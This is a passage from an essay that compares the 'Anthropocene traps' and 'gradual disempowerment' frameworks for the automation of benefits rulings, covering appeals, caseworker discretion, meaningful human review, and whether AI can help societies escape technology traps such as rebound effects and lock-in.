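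Another proposal is to improve forecasting, for example with conditional prediction markets. Traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it doesn't. Suppose traders expect a poverty rate of 10% if the government automates benefits and 12% if it doesn't. Automation may have little to do with the difference, because the government may be more likely to automate when the economy is doing well and poverty is lower anyway. Such markets can inform a decision, but someone still has to work out whether the policy would cause the predicted outcome.

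Kulveit and colleagues don't think that giving voters more direct power is enough. A direct democracy, for instance, might be more exposed to harmful changes in culture. They therefore call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and agency in a whole system of people, institutions and AI. This is their only proposal aimed directly at harm that arises even though each AI system does what its owner asks. It is also their least developed, and they acknowledge that there is no compelling picture yet of what success would look like.

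### A benefits agency automates its rulings

Public agencies already use AI to handle benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), AI helps staff in Michigan review food assistance cases and flags discrepancies, though the state says staff remain responsible for every decision. RNZ (2025) reported that a clause in a New Zealand bill would also let automated systems make decisions about sanctions on claimants, but the ministry said it had no plans to use automation that way.

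Even very simple automation can do serious damage. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded that they repay benefits if they appeared to have earned too much. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months, lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned $500 a week all year. The government later conceded that the method was unlawful.

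Suppose an agency makes a million rulings a year. Its caseworkers wrongly refuse 40,000 people, and a new program would wrongly refuse only 30,000. But claimants can talk to the caseworkers, who correct half of their mistakes, while the agency would correct only a fifth of the program's. The caseworkers would then leave 20,000 people wrongly without money, and the more accurate program would leave 24,000. The program would do better only if the agency corrected more than a third of the program's mistakes.

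Both accounts therefore support a working appeals process. In the traps framework, appeals matter because they protect well-being, and for Kulveit and colleagues also because they let claimants influence the agency. Neither group discusses benefits agencies, so the table applies their general advice to them.

| | Anthropocene traps | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Hardship, wrong refusals, and whether staff could take over | How often people overrule the program, whether appeals succeed, and who sets its rules |
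| Preserve | Trained caseworkers, a manual procedure and a choice of suppliers | Officials' discretion, rules that people can understand, and claimants' power to object |
| Forbid | Perhaps a system that the agency could not replace | Critical decisions, such as sanctions, without real human oversight |

The table includes the word "perhaps" because Jørgensen and colleagues recommend abilities and don't propose specific bans. Kulveit and colleagues are more willing to set limits in advance.

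The disempowerment argument gives more reason to value officials' discretion than the traps framework does. A caseworker at a benefits agency can excuse a missed appointment because the claimant was at a funeral, and can refuse to carry out an order she considers cruel. Some officials use the same discretion to favour their friends or mistreat people they dislike. A program could treat everyone alike, but a minister who wanted to cut payments would no longer need thousands of officials to cooperate. If studies showed that caseworkers were often unfair, the traps framework would give the agency a good reason to automate their work. Under the disempowerment argument, removing officials who could refuse orders would still be a loss.

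The conflict is clearest if automation works well. If the program cut the wait from six weeks to a day, made few mistakes and was easy to replace, the agency would have little reason under the framework to involve a person in each ruling. A rule requiring human oversight would slow payments to people who need them, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that their limits may involve this kind of sacrifice.

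One compromise is to let the program approve claims but leave refusals to people. An interviewee told RNZ that automatic renewal of benefits should be no problem if humans looked at the cases the program didn't renew. Most claimants would then get their money quickly, and nobody would lose it without a human decision. But caseworkers would see only difficult claims, so new caseworkers would have no easy ones to learn from.

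The agency could also give caseworkers a random 2% of all claims to decide without seeing the program's answer. At half an hour each, these 20,000 claims would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. This would preserve some expertise and provide a regular check on the program's accuracy. The agency still could not return quickly to deciding all million claims by hand, because that would take about 300 people.

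Human review can also become a formality. Doctors sometimes follow mistaken advice from AI, and a caseworker with three minutes per file might do the same. The agency could test for this by adding files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, Kulveit and colleagues would have little reason to count the review as human influence, even if every ruling has a person's name on it.

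Legal rights can give people real influence over decisions. Zußner argues in *Case 1* (2026) that under Austrian law, an algorithm that blocks a claim would in effect issue a formal rejection, which the applicant could appeal to an administrative court. British claimants have a right to a written explanation of any benefits decision they can appeal, according to the legal magazine Counsel. A plan by HHS, the US health department, encouraged states to tell people about automated systems, check for unjust denials and let people appeal to human reviewers. HHS drew up the plan under an executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

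These rights protect people in individual cases, but even someone who wins every appeal gets no say in the rules. The campaign group CCS Disability Action makes this complaint about New Zealand in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, saying that a change to automated welfare decisions passed with no public scrutiny.

The two accounts might also favour different laws. A broad law lets the agency experiment and adapt, which fits evolvability, but it also lets a later minister extend automation to sanctions without another vote. A narrow law prevents that extension but may also block useful improvements. Parliament could instead permit automation for five years at a time. It would have little choice but to renew if the agency could no longer manage without the program, so the agency should have to show before each vote that it still can.

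Limits on AI should be easier to maintain in benefits agencies than in most of the economy. A bank that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster rival, but benefits claimants can't go elsewhere. The main pressure to automate comes from the agency's budget, and a government can choose to pay for caseworkers.

### Can AI help people out of other traps?

AI could help with some of the abilities that make up evolvability. Jørgensen and colleagues consider foresight vital for avoiding technology traps, and AI can find patterns in more data than people could read. AI could also weaken masking. For example, a program that compares satellite images with shipping records might show a furniture maker that its wood came from illegal logging. Most innovations don't reveal their own side effects or those of other innovations, so this is a reason to treat AI differently.

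The case against using AI as a remedy is that people would once again be using technology to solve problems that technology created, which is how the innovation loop works. AI needs electricity, land and minerals, and its solutions can have side effects. Better information also won't resolve conflicts over questions such as who should pay to stop climate change.

A solution can continue the loop by creating a new problem and still be worth having. Manufacturers replaced many of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. The world was still much better off than it would have been with the original chemicals.

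Efficiency is a harder case because lower costs can increase use. Suppose AI plans shipping routes that use 10% less fuel per voyage. If cheaper shipping leads to 5% more voyages, total fuel use falls by 5.5%. If it leads to 15% more, fuel use rises by 3.5%, before counting the electricity the AI uses. The break-even point is about 11% more voyages. Without a binding cap on emissions, the software might therefore strengthen the overshoot trap. A cap would prevent the increase, and AI would make the cap cheaper to meet.

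The effects of switching an AI off also matter. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that geoengineering risks lock-in. If countries cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while continuing to emit carbon dioxide, suddenly stopping the spraying would cause rapid warming. A program that looks for illegal logging creates no such problem as long as inspectors keep their other methods, because losing it would leave them no worse off than before they had it. An electricity grid that only AI could balance would be closer to geoengineering. It might still be worthwhile if it allowed a country to stop burning coal, but the country would have partly escaped one trap by moving further into another.
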